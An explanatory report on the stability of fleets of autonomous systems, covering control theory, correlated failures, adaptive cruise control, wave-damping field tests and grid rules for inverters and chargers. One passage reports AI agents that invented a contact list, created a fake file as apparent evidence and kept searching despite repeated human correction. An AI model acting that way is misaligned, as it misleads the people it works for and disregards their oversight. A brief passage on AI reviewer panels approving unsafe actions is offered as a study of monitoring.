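# Keeping fleets of autonomous systems stable and within limits

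## Why can a fleet misbehave when each machine in it works as designed?

A fleet is a group of autonomous systems that operate at the same time and share software, an operator, a resource or an environment. Examples include one company's robotaxis, the trading programs active in one market, the home batteries attached to one power grid, and the AI agents that run on one language model. (An AI agent is a program that repeatedly plans a step, acts through software tools and observes the result.) Engineers mostly design and test such machines one at a time, but the fleet affects a city or a market through its aggregate behaviour, meaning what its members do in total, such as how many cars stand in a junction or how many shares go on sale in a minute.

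Machines that each work as designed can still cause harm together. Purchasing agents that each keep to their own limit can together overspend a budget. One robotaxi that stops when it cannot continue blocks a lane, but many that stop at once can obstruct traffic across a district, as happened in San Francisco and Wuhan. In *Looking Forward*, a survey of reliability problems in AI agents, Xing and Lin (2025) describe a general pattern in which agents pursuing their own goals in a shared environment keep changing it for one another, which can cause harm even when every agent behaves as intended. The tools for preventing this come largely from control theory, reliability engineering and market regulation, and most of the terms predate autonomous machines.

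### Feedback, gain and delay

Feedback occurs when a system's output becomes part of its input. For example, when a trading program sells, the price falls, and the program reads the lower price before it acts again. Hammond and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that such a loop can amplify or dampen behaviour, and that among many agents it often runs through their environment, because each agent's action changes what the others respond to.

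Whether a disturbance grows or shrinks depends on gain, the size of a response divided by the size of the disturbance that caused it. In a loop with a gain of 0.8, a disturbance of 10 units comes back as 8, then as 6.4, and after ten rounds is down to about 1. With a gain of 1.2, the same disturbance reaches about 62 units after ten rounds. A loudspeaker placed too near its microphone howls for this reason. The lecture notes *Signals and Systems* state that the combined gain of the forward and feedback paths must stay below one to prevent the howl.

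Delay can destabilize a control loop even when every correction is the right size. Suppose a grid has a surplus of 10 megawatts, and once a minute a fleet of batteries, all working as designed, changes its charging by the surplus it last read. With fresh readings, the surplus is gone after one minute. With readings one minute old, the batteries keep adding demand after the surplus has vanished, and the surplus repeatedly cycles through 10, 10, 0, −10, −10 and 0 megawatts. With readings two minutes old, the swings grow, to a deficit of 20 megawatts and then a surplus of 40.

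Damping is any feature that makes a disturbance shrink over time or as it passes from one member to the next. A smaller correction would provide damping here. If the batteries offset only half of the surplus each minute, the swings would die away even with readings two minutes old.

### Damping is not the same as bounding

A bound is a limit that the system must not cross, whatever action it selects. Damping, by contrast, concerns where the system settles. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) expresses both ideas mathematically.

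For damping, let V measure the system's distance from its target, with V = 0 at the target and V > 0 everywhere else. The controller must keep dV/dt ≤ −γ(V), where γ(0) = 0 and γ increases with V. This means the distance must shrink, and the minimum rate is higher when the system is further from its target.

To define safety for a system with a limit, let h be the margin left before the limit, so that h is positive inside the limit and zero at it. The system is safe if h never falls below zero once it has started at or above zero, a property mathematicians call forward invariance. A controller achieves this by ensuring that dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin may shrink, but the maximum rate falls as the margin does. For example, suppose h is a car's spare following distance and α(h) is 0.5h per second. The car may close the gap at up to 10 metres per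 second when it has 20 metres to spare and at up to 1 metre per second when it has 2, but it may not close the gap at all when it has none.

A system can be bounded or damped without being both. The batteries that swing forever between a surplus and a deficit of 10 megawatts stay within a limit of 15, so they are bounded but undamped. A car that recovers its following distance in ever smaller swings is damped, but it is not bounded if the first swing makes it hit the car ahead.

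Damping alone does not guarantee that a fleet stays within its limits. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes that if a system reliably returns to a set of states (an asymptotically stable set), it never leaves that set once inside. But that set is the target itself, and the limit that matters usually lies elsewhere. Damping guarantees that limit only if the system starts in a region that damping keeps it from leaving and that lies wholly inside the limit. Ames and colleagues consider this approach too restrictive, because it turns every smaller region around the target into a limit as well. Their own condition leaves the system free inside the limit and drives it back if noise pushes it out, but does not reduce oscillation within the limit. A fleet therefore needs both damping and a condition that enforces the limit.

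### Four routes to collective failure

A common trigger is an event that many machines encounter at once and respond to in the same way. *This One Simple Trick Disrupts Digital Communities* (2018) reports that during the Los Angeles fires of December 2017, police determined that navigation systems were directing drivers around the closed 405 highway through burning neighbourhoods. The human drivers of those cars could see the flames. *Disrupting the Coming Robot Stampedes* (2018) imagines the same event with thousands of self-driving cars, whose guidance systems all select one ridge road into the fire because the satellite map is out of date. The scenario is fictional, but identical software and data are enough to make every car choose the same road.

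**A reaction passed from member to member** can grow as it spreads. This happened among automated traders on 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading volume was almost eight times that of the same period a day earlier. Hammond and colleagues note that later studies concluded that high-frequency programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances, but did not cause it. They add that traders using similar strategies can create such instability by acting in sync on the same signal, so a common trigger and a chain reaction may work together.

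Beliefs spread from machine to machine the same way sales do. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies share a chat and a file store. In mid-2025 one agent invented a list of 93 contacts. A second, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days while humans repeatedly told them there was no list. The error spread even though the agents ran on different companies' models.

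**A shared resource saturates** when the members' combined demand exceeds its capacity. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. A few hundred such assistants could fill the restaurants on a Saturday night with bookings that mostly go unused. Hammond and colleagues also report a test called GovSim, in which Piatti and colleagues had 15 language models manage a fishery, a pasture and industrial pollution. The best models of 2024 achieved a survival rate of only 54%, and in the remaining cases the agents used up the resource. In physical fleets the scarce resource is often space. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) warns that large groups of agents can fall into deadlock, where each waits for another to move, or livelock, where all keep moving and none makes progress, even if engineers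 have shown each agent to be safe on its own.

**A common-mode fault** is one defect present in many members of a fleet because they share software or a service. For example, a bad update can immobilise every car that installs it. Backup equipment may not help. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the problem inside a single car, which carries cameras, radar and laser scanners so that one can cover for another. A software fault that freezes or delays the data before the car combines them defeats this backup, and a calibration fault can do so while each sensor still appears to work normally.

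### Why large numbers do not average the risk away

Errors in a big fleet cancel out only if they are unrelated. In that case, some machines draw too much power while others draw too little, and the total hardly changes.

Let each of n machines contribute an uncertain amount with variance σ², and let every pair have correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means moving in lockstep. The variance of the total is the sum of the n separate variances, nσ², plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the n(n−1) ordered pairs. The square root of that sum is the standard deviation of the total:

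σ√(n(1 + (n−1)ρ))

The number of pairs grows with the square of n, and for this reason a small correlation matters so much in a large fleet.

| Machines | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2σ | 3.3σ | 4.4σ |
| 100 | 10σ | 14σ | 33σ |
| 1,000 | 32σ | 105σ | 318σ |
| 10,000 | 100σ | 1,005σ | 3,164σ |

In a trial of ten machines, a correlation of 0.1 between their errors is barely visible. In a fleet of 1,000, it makes the swings of the total ten times as large as they would be if the machines were unrelated. Those 1,000 machines average out their errors only as well as ten independent ones would. Adding more machines never brings the uncertainty per machine below σ√ρ, where σ is the standard deviation of one machine's error and ρ is the correlation.

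A correlation of that size can come from a rare event. Suppose that each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of breaking down independently on any day, and that one day in a thousand a bad update stops them all. The correlation between any two cars' stoppages is then about 0.09. The expected number of stopped cars rises only from 10 a day to 11. The standard deviation rises from about 3 to about 31, but it is a poor guide to any single day, because about ten cars stop on nearly every day and the whole fleet stops about once in three years. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a design analysis for computing hardware in space, makes the same point about satellites: the risk to the mission depends on the distribution of joint losses as well as on their mean. It advises designers to limit the fraction of capacity that any one event can remove,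 for example by splitting software updates, encryption keys and power supplies into separate groups.

The classic evidence that failures are correlated comes from an experiment by Knight and Leveson. They tested the practice of having several teams write the same program independently so that the other versions can outvote one version's mistakes. As *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus have since repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, and again found substantial common failure. A study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, cited by Reid and colleagues, found that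 when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. These results don't give a value of ρ for a fleet of taxis or batteries, but they do make zero a poor default. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) concludes that designers must measure diversity rather than assume it.

Using different models as reviewers also adds little protection if they all rely on the same evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated panels of three AI reviewers in which two votes decide the outcome. When all three relied on the same faulty evidence, the panel approved unsafe actions 97.3% of the time. Changing only the model labels lowered this to 96.8%, while giving the reviewers separate paths to the evidence lowered it to 6.72%. The programmers wrote the faults into the simulation, so the figures illustrate the effect of shared dependence but don't estimate how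 often real panels fail.

### What a test of one machine cannot find

Testing a single machine can't show how its behavior correlates with another's, whether it is part of a feedback loop that runs through other machines' reactions, or whether a junction will jam when the fortieth car arrives. A mathematical guarantee that holds for one machine may also fail for several. Q-learning, a standard method by which a program learns the value of its actions from rewards, provably converges on the best policy for a single learner under modest conditions. But Hammond and colleagues note that it can cycle without ever settling when there are several learners whose interests partly conflict.

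Improving the individual machines does not remove this problem. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025) notes that highly intelligent agents can easily form a problematic system if they coordinate badly. *Testing System Intelligence* (2023) lists bottlenecks, unfairness and loss of safety as results of integrating self-driving cars carelessly.

Reid and colleagues therefore recommend testing the assembled system. Testers start with a few agents in a sandbox (a sealed trial environment), let them interact over many rounds, and inject faults such as late replies, corrupted messages and missing partners to see whether the group contains the damage or amplifies it. Then they add agents and realism step by step. This finds more problems than separate tests do, but not all of them. A clean trial with 50 machines is weak evidence of how 5,000 will behave because, as Xing and Lin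 point out, some behaviours appear only at scale. They also note that a small change, such as the arrival of new agents, can abruptly tip a whole system into a different pattern.

### What a fleet makes easier

*Robot Companions* (2011) lists reliability as the first advantage of collective robotics because a system of many independent elements keeps working when some of them fail. This argument is sound when the elements are independent, but shared software undermines that assumption.

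But sameness also has advantages. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) note in *Distributional AGI Safety* that agents copied from one base model may be less at odds with one another, and that a coordinating agent can in principle communicate with every member without going through layers of management. A lesson from one robotaxi's near miss can reach every other car in the next update, whereas human drivers mostly have to learn it one at a time. The operator can also slow, correct or stop the whole fleet with one instruction. An update can spread a defect as fast as a correction, however, and because the machines are so alike, the whole fleet can fail at once.

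Central correction also requires a single body that can control the whole fleet. Reid and colleagues find that an organisation which governs every agent in a system can apply all the available controls itself, but can no longer do so once other organisations' agents take part. That can happen without anyone deciding it, for example when a customer sends their own AI agent to deal with a company's service agent.

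## How does a disturbance grow as it passes from machine to machine, and what damps it?

The best-measured example of a disturbance passing from machine to machine is a line of cars on a motorway. Each car responds mainly to the one directly ahead, so when one brakes, the cars behind it brake in turn, each a little more or less sharply than the one ahead. If most brake more sharply, the disturbance grows into a stop-and-go wave, also called a phantom traffic jam because it needs no accident or bottleneck. A line has string stability when a disturbance does not grow as it passes from car to car.

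Many cars already follow the car ahead automatically. Adaptive cruise control measures that car's distance and speed, usually with radar, and works the accelerator and brakes to keep a gap the driver selects. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) reports that by mid-2018 it was available on 16 of the 20 best-selling cars in the United States. These cars have thousands of separate owners, but they behave as a fleet because every copy of a model responds to the car ahead in the same way.

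### From one car's rule to a gain per car

The same study describes such a car with a simple rule, which reproduced the measured behaviour well:

acceleration = k1(gap − τ·speed) + k2(speed of the car ahead − own speed)

Here τ is the time gap, the distance to the car ahead expressed in seconds of travel. At 30 metres per second, a time gap of 1.5 seconds is 45 metres. The setting k1 determines how strongly the car corrects errors in distance, and k2 determines how strongly it matches the speed of the car ahead. Real systems also leave a few extra metres so that stopped cars don't touch, but that constant drops out of the analysis.

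Suppose the whole line is moving steadily. Let u be a small deviation in the speed of the car ahead, v the resulting deviation in the follower's speed, and g the deviation in the gap. The rule then gives two equations:

dv/dt = k1(g − τv) + k2(u − v)

dg/dt = u − v

The Laplace transform, a standard tool of control theory, turns such equations into algebra by replacing "rate of change of" with multiplication by a variable s. With capital letters for the transformed quantities, the second equation becomes G = (U − V)/s. Putting that into the first and multiplying by s gives

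s²V = k1(U − V) − k1τsV + k2s(U − V)

Collecting the terms in V on one side gives the transfer function, the ratio of the follower's speed change to the leader's:

Γ(s) = V/U = (k2s + k1) / (s² + (k1τ + k2)s + k1)

To find the response to a steady ripple, set s = jω, where j is the square root of −1 and ω is 2π divided by the ripple's period. The size of Γ is then the gain of one car, and its square is

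|Γ(jω)|² = (k1² + k2²ω²) / ((k1 − ω²)² + (k1τ + k2)²ω²)

No ripple grows if the top of this fraction never exceeds the bottom. Multiplying out the bottom, cancelling the terms that appear in both and dividing by ω² leaves ω² + k1(k1τ² + 2k2τ − 2) ≥ 0. Very slow ripples have an ω close to zero and get no help from the first term, so the line is string stable only if

k1τ² + 2k2τ ≥ 2

*Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, a review by Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), gives a general version of this condition for any rule based on the gap and the two speeds. The condition also explains why engineers gave up on cars that keep a fixed distance at every speed. Such a car has τ = 0, which makes the left side zero whatever k1 and k2 are.

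### A line that fails and two that pass

With τ = 1.5 seconds, k1 = 0.02 and k2 = 0.13, the left side is 0.045 + 0.39, or about 0.44, so the line of cars fails the condition. Ripples with a period longer than about 36 seconds grow, and shorter ones shrink. Growth is greatest at a period of about 56 seconds, where each car multiplies the ripple by 1.27. If the leader's speed varies at that period by 1 km/h either side of its average, the fifth follower's varies by 3.4 km/h and the tenth's by 11 km/h.

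The ripple would stop growing if each car responded more strongly or kept a longer gap. The table shows the same 56-second ripple passing through ten cars in each case.

| Settings | τ (seconds) | k1 | k2 | k1τ² + 2k2τ | 1 km/h ripple after ten cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak response | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 11 km/h |
| Strong response | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.25 | 0.92 km/h |
| Weak response, long gap | 5.5 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 2.04 | 0.31 km/h |

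The strong response barely reduces a ripple this slow, but it cuts a 15-second ripple to a fifth of its size over the same ten cars.

### A steady follower in an unsteady line

The failing car would pass a test behind a leader driving at constant speed. If it starts too close, it drifts back to the right distance, and after a minute only about 1% of the error remains. This is local stability (also called plant stability), and any positive values of k1 and k2 provide it when there is no sensing delay. String stability is a stricter requirement because it concerns how the follower responds while its leader's speed is still changing. If all the cars in the line are alike, engineers can test for it with just two, by having the leader vary its speed slowly enough and comparing how much each car's speed swings.

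Delay widens the difference between the two kinds of stability. Suppose the car's readings of the gap and of the other car's speed are d seconds old, while it knows its own speed at once. Repeating the derivation gives

k1τ² + 2k2τ ≥ 2 + 2d(k1τ + k2)

The strong settings in the table satisfy this only if the delay is below about 0.14 seconds. With a delay of half a second, the same car needs a time gap of at least 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.4 with no delay. In theory, ignoring collisions, a single follower with those settings would still settle behind a steady leader with a delay of as much as six seconds. A manufacturer that checks only for local stability could therefore miss a delay more than 40 times longer than the line can tolerate.

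### What commercial cruise control does

*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. Each test car used adaptive cruise control to follow a lead car that drove set speed patterns, such as alternating between 55 and 49 mph or slowing briefly by up to 20 mph. Satellite receivers recorded both cars' positions and speeds over more than 1,200 miles. The researchers then fitted the rule above, with a sensing delay, to each test car at its shortest and longest following settings.

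All 14 fits were string unstable by a wide margin. The left side of the condition came to between 0.30 and 0.89, but it needs to be at least 2 even without delay. The fitted delays, which ran from 0.15 to 0.99 seconds, would have made even the strong settings in the table string unstable. All the k1 values were below 0.08 and all the k2 values below 0.34, so these cars respond gently. Korbmacher and his co-authors attribute the instability to manufacturers' preference for a smooth and comfortable ride, which leads to slow responses.

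The researchers checked the fits with a line of eight real cars. A computer-controlled leader slowed from 50 to 44 mph, and seven identical cars followed with their cruise control at its shortest following-distance setting. Each braked harder than the one before. The last fell below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its cruise control works, and the system returned control to the driver. The drop in speed had grown from 6 mph to about 25 mph, an average factor of about 1.23 per car. The fitted model underestimated this growth, predicting that the last car would slow only to about 34 mph.

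This test covered only one line of one car model, but other tests had similar results. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a Swedish test in which five cars from four manufacturers took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond and amplified disturbances. They also describe a Hungarian test of ten cars with the same outcome. On public roads, researchers drove seven cars in a line for almost 500 km and found that lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable, with a risk of collision when speeds oscillated.

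Earlier simulations had produced far more promising results. In one, traffic jams almost vanished when a fifth of the cars had suitable cruise control. But the simulated controllers had stable settings, and many of the models left out the delays and mechanical lags of real cars. The simulations provide good evidence that cruise control can calm traffic, but little evidence about whether the cars on sale do.

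A line of cars that is unstable in the model may amplify only some disturbances. Gunter and colleagues found that a 2015 luxury electric car was string unstable at both its shortest and longest settings, but that moderately long lines of these cars could still damp some disturbances. This fits the worked example, where only ripples with periods longer than 36 seconds grow.

Cruise control that amplifies disturbances is not necessarily worse than the people it replaces, since human drivers amplify them too. The two Gunter studies do not settle that comparison. Korbmacher and his co-authors conclude that commercial systems are often worse than people at keeping traffic stable. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) also favours human drivers. It compares lines of 24 following vehicles and calculates the extra fuel and emissions that commercial cruise control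 causes.

### What longer gaps cost

Drivers can already choose a longer gap, and in simulations the longest setting slowed the disturbance's growth for nearly all of the seven models. But the longest settings were only about two seconds, and cars that respond as weakly as the one in the worked example would need more than five.

Gaps that long would greatly reduce the number of cars a road can carry. Suppose each car and its standstill reserve take up 8 metres and traffic moves at 100 km/h. A lane can then carry at most about 2,000 cars an hour with a time gap of 1.5 seconds, but only about 620 with a gap of 5.5 seconds. Much smaller gaps also seem to reduce capacity on real roads. Korbmacher and his co-authors cite a study of eight drivers in which cruise control left longer gaps in heavy traffic than human driving did.

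Other drivers also move into the gap. At 100 km/h, a 1.5-second gap is about 42 metres long. A car that cuts into the middle of it leaves the follower about 18 metres, or 0.7 seconds. The follower then brakes to restore its distance, which starts a new disturbance. The team that drove seven cars on public roads found it hard to keep them together because other drivers kept changing lanes aggressively around them.

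A stronger response avoids both problems, but it makes the ride less smooth and, as the delay formula shows, works only if the sensors are quick.

### One controlled car on a ring road

If every car had to be string stable, the benefits would have to wait until most cars on the road were replaced. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether controlling one car could damp the waves that form among human drivers. They put 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres around, following an earlier Japanese experiment in which waves had formed without a bottleneck or lane change. They told the drivers to drive as if in rush hour and to catch up whenever a gap opened. A computer could control the speed of one car while a person steered it.

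A stop-and-go wave appeared in every run. After it had lasted at least 45 seconds, the researchers switched on the controlled car, and the wave died away. Compared with when the wave was present, fuel use fell by up to 40% and the number of cars passing a point rose by up to 15%. In another run, a trained human driver damped the wave in place of the computer, so the benefit comes from the style of driving rather than automation itself. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes a run in which the wave came back once the controlled car returned to human driving.

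The method is to drive at the average speed of the traffic. A car that does so covers the same distance in the same time as its neighbours, but with far less braking and accelerating. One controller, FollowerStopper, commands a chosen steady speed whenever the gap to the car ahead is large enough. As the gap shrinks, it shifts the commanded speed towards that of the car ahead and then towards zero. Another controller calculates the average from the car's own recent speeds, so it needs no outside input.

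On a ring, a disturbance comes back to the car that started it, as it also does between rivals who react to each other. Whether it grows then depends on the gain around the whole loop. If each of 20 drivers enlarges a wave by 5%, together they multiply it by about 2.7 on each lap. One car can stop the growth by passing on less than 38% of what reaches it.

The controlled car could damp the wave more easily on the ring than it could on a motorway. The ring had one lane, so nobody could move into the gap that the car opened, and the wave had to pass through the car on every lap. The drivers were told to close gaps, which kept them from smoothing the traffic themselves but may also have made waves more likely.

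### A hundred cars in Tennessee

A consortium called CIRCLES tested the idea in traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, running 100 specially equipped cars from 14 to 18 November 2022 (Vanderbilt University, *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency*). The project's final report, *CIRCLES*, puts them at more than 2% of local traffic. The project aimed to improve the traffic's energy efficiency by at least 10%, according to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025). Along 4.2 miles of the road, 276 cameras on tall poles tracked every vehicle.

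*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes the cars as a mixed fleet. They took part in a two-level system in which a central server estimated traffic conditions and published target speeds, and each car combined its target with its own sensor readings. Different cars ran different controllers. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes one that the team trained by trial and error in simulation before it went on the road.

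The most detailed measurement concerns a single one of the hundred cars. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, drove a Toyota RAV4 through the morning rush hour on 16 November with a controller that used the car's standard sensors. At every moment the controller calculated three accelerations and applied the lowest. One steered the car towards the target speed, one anticipated the car ahead, and one enforced a safety limit. The limit is the highest speed from which the car could still stop if the car ahead braked as hard as possible:

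v_safe = √(2b(h − s₀ + v_lead²/(2b_lead)))

Here h is the gap, s₀ is the minimum distance, v_lead is the speed of the car ahead, and b and b_lead are the maximum braking rates of the following car and the car ahead. If the gap is 20 metres, the minimum distance is 5 metres, both cars can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and the car ahead is travelling at 10 metres per second, the following car's speed limit is about 17 metres per second. The controller both damps disturbances and keeps the car within this limit. The guarantee holds only if the car starts within the limit and no other vehicle makes an unsafe lane change in front of it.

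The team compared vehicles ahead of the car with vehicles behind it in the same lane as one wave passed. The variance of speed, a measure of how much speeds differ from their average, was 19.6 m²/s² among vehicles up to 1,400 metres ahead and 9.4 m²/s² among those up to 400 metres behind, which is 52% lower. But oscillations reappeared about 600 metres behind the car. Over the first 1,200 metres behind it, the variance was only 11% lower than in front, and over the first 1,400 metres it was 5% higher.

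This is good evidence that one car can break up a wave in live traffic, but it comes from one car and one wave. It does not show whether the hundred cars together reached the 10% target, and they may have been too far apart to do so. If cars in dense traffic are about 20 metres apart, a 2% share puts the controlled cars about a kilometre apart in each lane, while the RAV4's effect was strong over only 600 metres.

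The consortium published its main papers on the test together in February 2025. The overview, *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test*, is chiefly a guide to running such a large experiment in live traffic. Fuel savings are harder to establish than smoother speeds, because the consortium estimated fuel use with models of each type of vehicle, whereas the ring-road team recorded it from the cars. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* notes that the energy results depend heavily on the accuracy of those models, and reports checks of them against real cars run on rollers. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses nine weeks of weekday peak traffic from the Nashville cameras to generate more than 500,000 vehicle paths. It estimates what smoothing could save rather than measuring what controlled cars did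 save.

Cut-ins matter even more for a car that absorbs waves than for one on ordinary cruise control. If the leader's speed swings by 5 metres per second either side of the average every 56 seconds, a follower that holds the average speed must let its gap vary by about 90 metres. Stern's team warned that large gaps may encourage lane changes on roads with several lanes. In Tennessee, a close cut-in could switch off the RAV4's controller, and the driver had to restore a suitable gap before switching it on again.

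### What communication adds, and what happens when it fails

Radar shows the follower that the car ahead has changed speed, but only after it has done so. If that car transmits its acceleration by radio, the follower can act sooner. Let the follower add a fraction k3 of the transmitted acceleration to its own, and ignore radio delay for simplicity. The derivation then gives a lower threshold, for any k3 between 0 and 1:

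k1τ² + 2k2τ ≥ 2(1 − k3)

With k3 = 0.8, the threshold falls from 2 to 0.4, so the weak settings from the worked example, which scored 0.44, now pass at a time gap of 1.5 seconds. The follower becomes string stable without a longer gap or a more abrupt response to its radar.

Experiments support this. Korbmacher and colleagues report a test in which radio contact let cars follow at a time gap of 0.6 seconds, compared with 1.1 to 2.2 seconds for ordinary adaptive cruise control. Under the assumptions used above, a lane at 100 km/h could carry about 4,000 cars an hour at 0.6 seconds and between 1,450 and 2,600 at the ordinary gaps. In another test, the same four cars amplified disturbances without communication and damped them with it. A link to the car directly ahead gives much of the benefit, so the cars don't all need to be linked to one another. However, each test involved only a few cars,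 and Korbmacher and colleagues doubt that the technology will spread soon, because it would require large changes to infrastructure and regulation.

When the link fails, k3 drops to zero. The weak settings then miss the threshold again, and the worst ripple again grows by 27% per car. Cars that were using the link to follow closely have a more urgent problem, because they must open their gaps. At 100 km/h, going from 0.6 to 1.5 seconds takes 25 metres per car. If ten followers lose contact at once, the last must drop back 250 metres relative to the leader, which sends a strong slowdown into the traffic behind. A line that depends on communication therefore needs a way to open its gaps gradually, and enough distance at the start to do so safely.

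The Tennessee controller had a less demanding fallback because its car did not use the link to follow closely. The controller took its target speed from the central server when connected. Hayat and colleagues had it otherwise target the average speed of the car ahead over roughly one wave period. The car then had no information about traffic further down the road, but it could still damp a wave.

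Loss of the radar signal was harder to handle. It happened several times during the test, and the researchers suggest hills, curves and radar faults as possible causes. Without a correction, the controller could greatly overestimate the gap and accelerate far too much. Holding the last reading avoids that, but if the reading came from a slow moment, the car can get stuck driving slowly while the car ahead moves out of radar range. The team therefore made the controller gradually increase its assumed gap while the signal was missing, so that the car sped up until the radar found the car ahead again.

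## Why do machines act at the same moment, and how can their actions be spread out?

Machines can act at the same moment when they all respond to the same signal, such as a clock reaching 10 p.m., a price falling or power returning after a cut. If n machines follow the same rule and each raises its demand by p, total demand jumps by n × p. Designers can prevent this jump by making the machines act at different times or by making each machine's response proportional to the size of the problem.

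### Solar panels with a single cut-off

The frequency of an electricity grid shows whether supply matches demand. In Europe it is normally 50 hertz (cycles per second), and it rises when generators supply more power than customers use. Until 2011, according to FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), German generators on low-voltage networks had to disconnect when the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. (FNN is the grid forum of VDE, Germany's electrical engineering association.)

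The rule makes sense for one house, because a generator should not add power to a grid that already has too much. But as solar power spread, the rule came to cover far more capacity. *Grid-related ancillary services*, from the German economics ministry (BMWi), estimates that it equaled 9 to 13 large power plants. The European grid's balancing reserve can cover up to 3 gigawatts. On a sunny day, a small surplus could therefore have made the panels disconnect together and left a shortage larger than the reserve, even with every device working as designed.

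In July 2012 the German government ordered a retrofit of solar inverters, the devices that convert a panel's direct current into the grid's alternating current. The ordinance, which the Bundesministerium der Justiz publishes as *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (2012), required grid operators to reset low-voltage inverters, wherever possible, to reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose. If an inverter could not do that, they had to give it one of 16 cut-off frequencies between 50.25 and 51 hertz. If even that would have meant replacing the inverter, they could leave it unchanged.

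The ordinance required operators to spread the cut-offs evenly over the total power, rather than over the number of inverters, so that each step would remove about the same amount of power. If the inverters supply 12 gigawatts, a single cut-off at 50.2 hertz removes all 12 at once. With 16 cut-offs, only 0.75 gigawatts is lost at a time, and the frequency may stop rising before most inverters reach their cut-off.

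If a group of inverters reconnected as soon as the frequency fell, it could push the frequency up again and switch off and on repeatedly. The ordinance therefore required inverters with scattered cut-offs to wait at least 30 seconds before reconnecting.

For low frequencies, the ordinance lowered the cut-off for retrofitted inverters to 47.5 hertz instead of giving them different cut-offs. It kept them connected longer because disconnecting generators helps when the grid has too much power but worsens a shortage. The inverters would still all disconnect together at 47.5 hertz, so the method works only if the frequency stays above that level.

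### Proportional response

Engineers call the gradual reduction a droop response. Each inverter measures the frequency f and, above 50.2 hertz, cuts its output by

cut = output × s × (f − 50.2)

where s is the slope of the response. Suppose s is 0.4 per hertz and the inverters again supply 12 gigawatts. At 50.3 hertz they cut 4% of their output, or 0.48 gigawatts, and at 50.7 hertz they cut 20%, or 2.4 gigawatts. The inverters still act at the same moment, but the total response now grows with the surplus. In terms of gain, a single cut-off has no response below 50.2 hertz and an enormous one at that point, whereas droop has a moderate gain throughout.

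Droop needs no random numbers or communication, because every inverter can measure the frequency itself. But if the slope is too steep and the inverters respond late, they can overshoot repeatedly, like the batteries that kept responding to a grid surplus after it had gone.

Droop has been mandatory for solar inverters across Europe since 2018, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability*, which also reports cases of it steadying the frequency. Germany's older inverters were harder to change. Better rules for new systems took effect in April 2011, but the ordinance set deadlines for old ones from August 2013 to December 2014, and a qualified electrician had to carry out each retrofit. In August 2014, pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* reported that about 90,000 mid-sized installations had been due for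 retrofitting by May, but that the work was delayed because so many owners, installers, manufacturers and network operators had to take part.

### A random delay for car chargers

In Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) require private electric-car chargers to be sold with jitter, a random delay added so that many machines do not act at the same moment. Each time a charger is about to start charging or change its rate, it must wait for a new random time of up to 600 seconds, set to the nearest second.

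*Complying with the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2022), guidance from the government's Office for Product Safety and Standards, gives two examples of events that can trigger many chargers at the same time: the return of power after an outage and a signal from a tariff that varies by time of day. The regulations could also create a third trigger, because they require chargers sold without a flexible tariff or similar agreement to come with default hours that avoid the weekday peaks, from 8 to 11 a.m. and from 4 to 10 p.m. If many owners plug in after work and keep the default, their chargers may all be set to start at 10 p.m.

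Suppose 100,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts each are waiting. Without jitter, demand jumps by

100,000 × 7 kW = 700,000 kW = 700 MW

With delays spread evenly over ten minutes, demand rises by about 70 megawatts a minute, which gives power stations time to raise their output. The rise is also smooth, because about 167 chargers start in an average second and that number typically varies by only about 13.

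The change in load is smooth only if the chargers draw their delays independently. If a software fault made them all draw the same delay, the full 700-megawatt step would still happen, a few minutes later.

Jitter slows the rise in demand but does not reduce the total energy the cars need. It lowers the peak only if each task is shorter than the period over which the starts are spread. If a task takes time D and the random delays cover a longer period T, about D/T of the machines are active at once. When one-minute downloads start at random times over ten minutes, about a tenth of the fleet is downloading at any moment. But cars that charge for four hours are all still charging when the last one starts, so the peak remains 700 megawatts. To lower it, the chargers must take turns over the night or charge more slowly.

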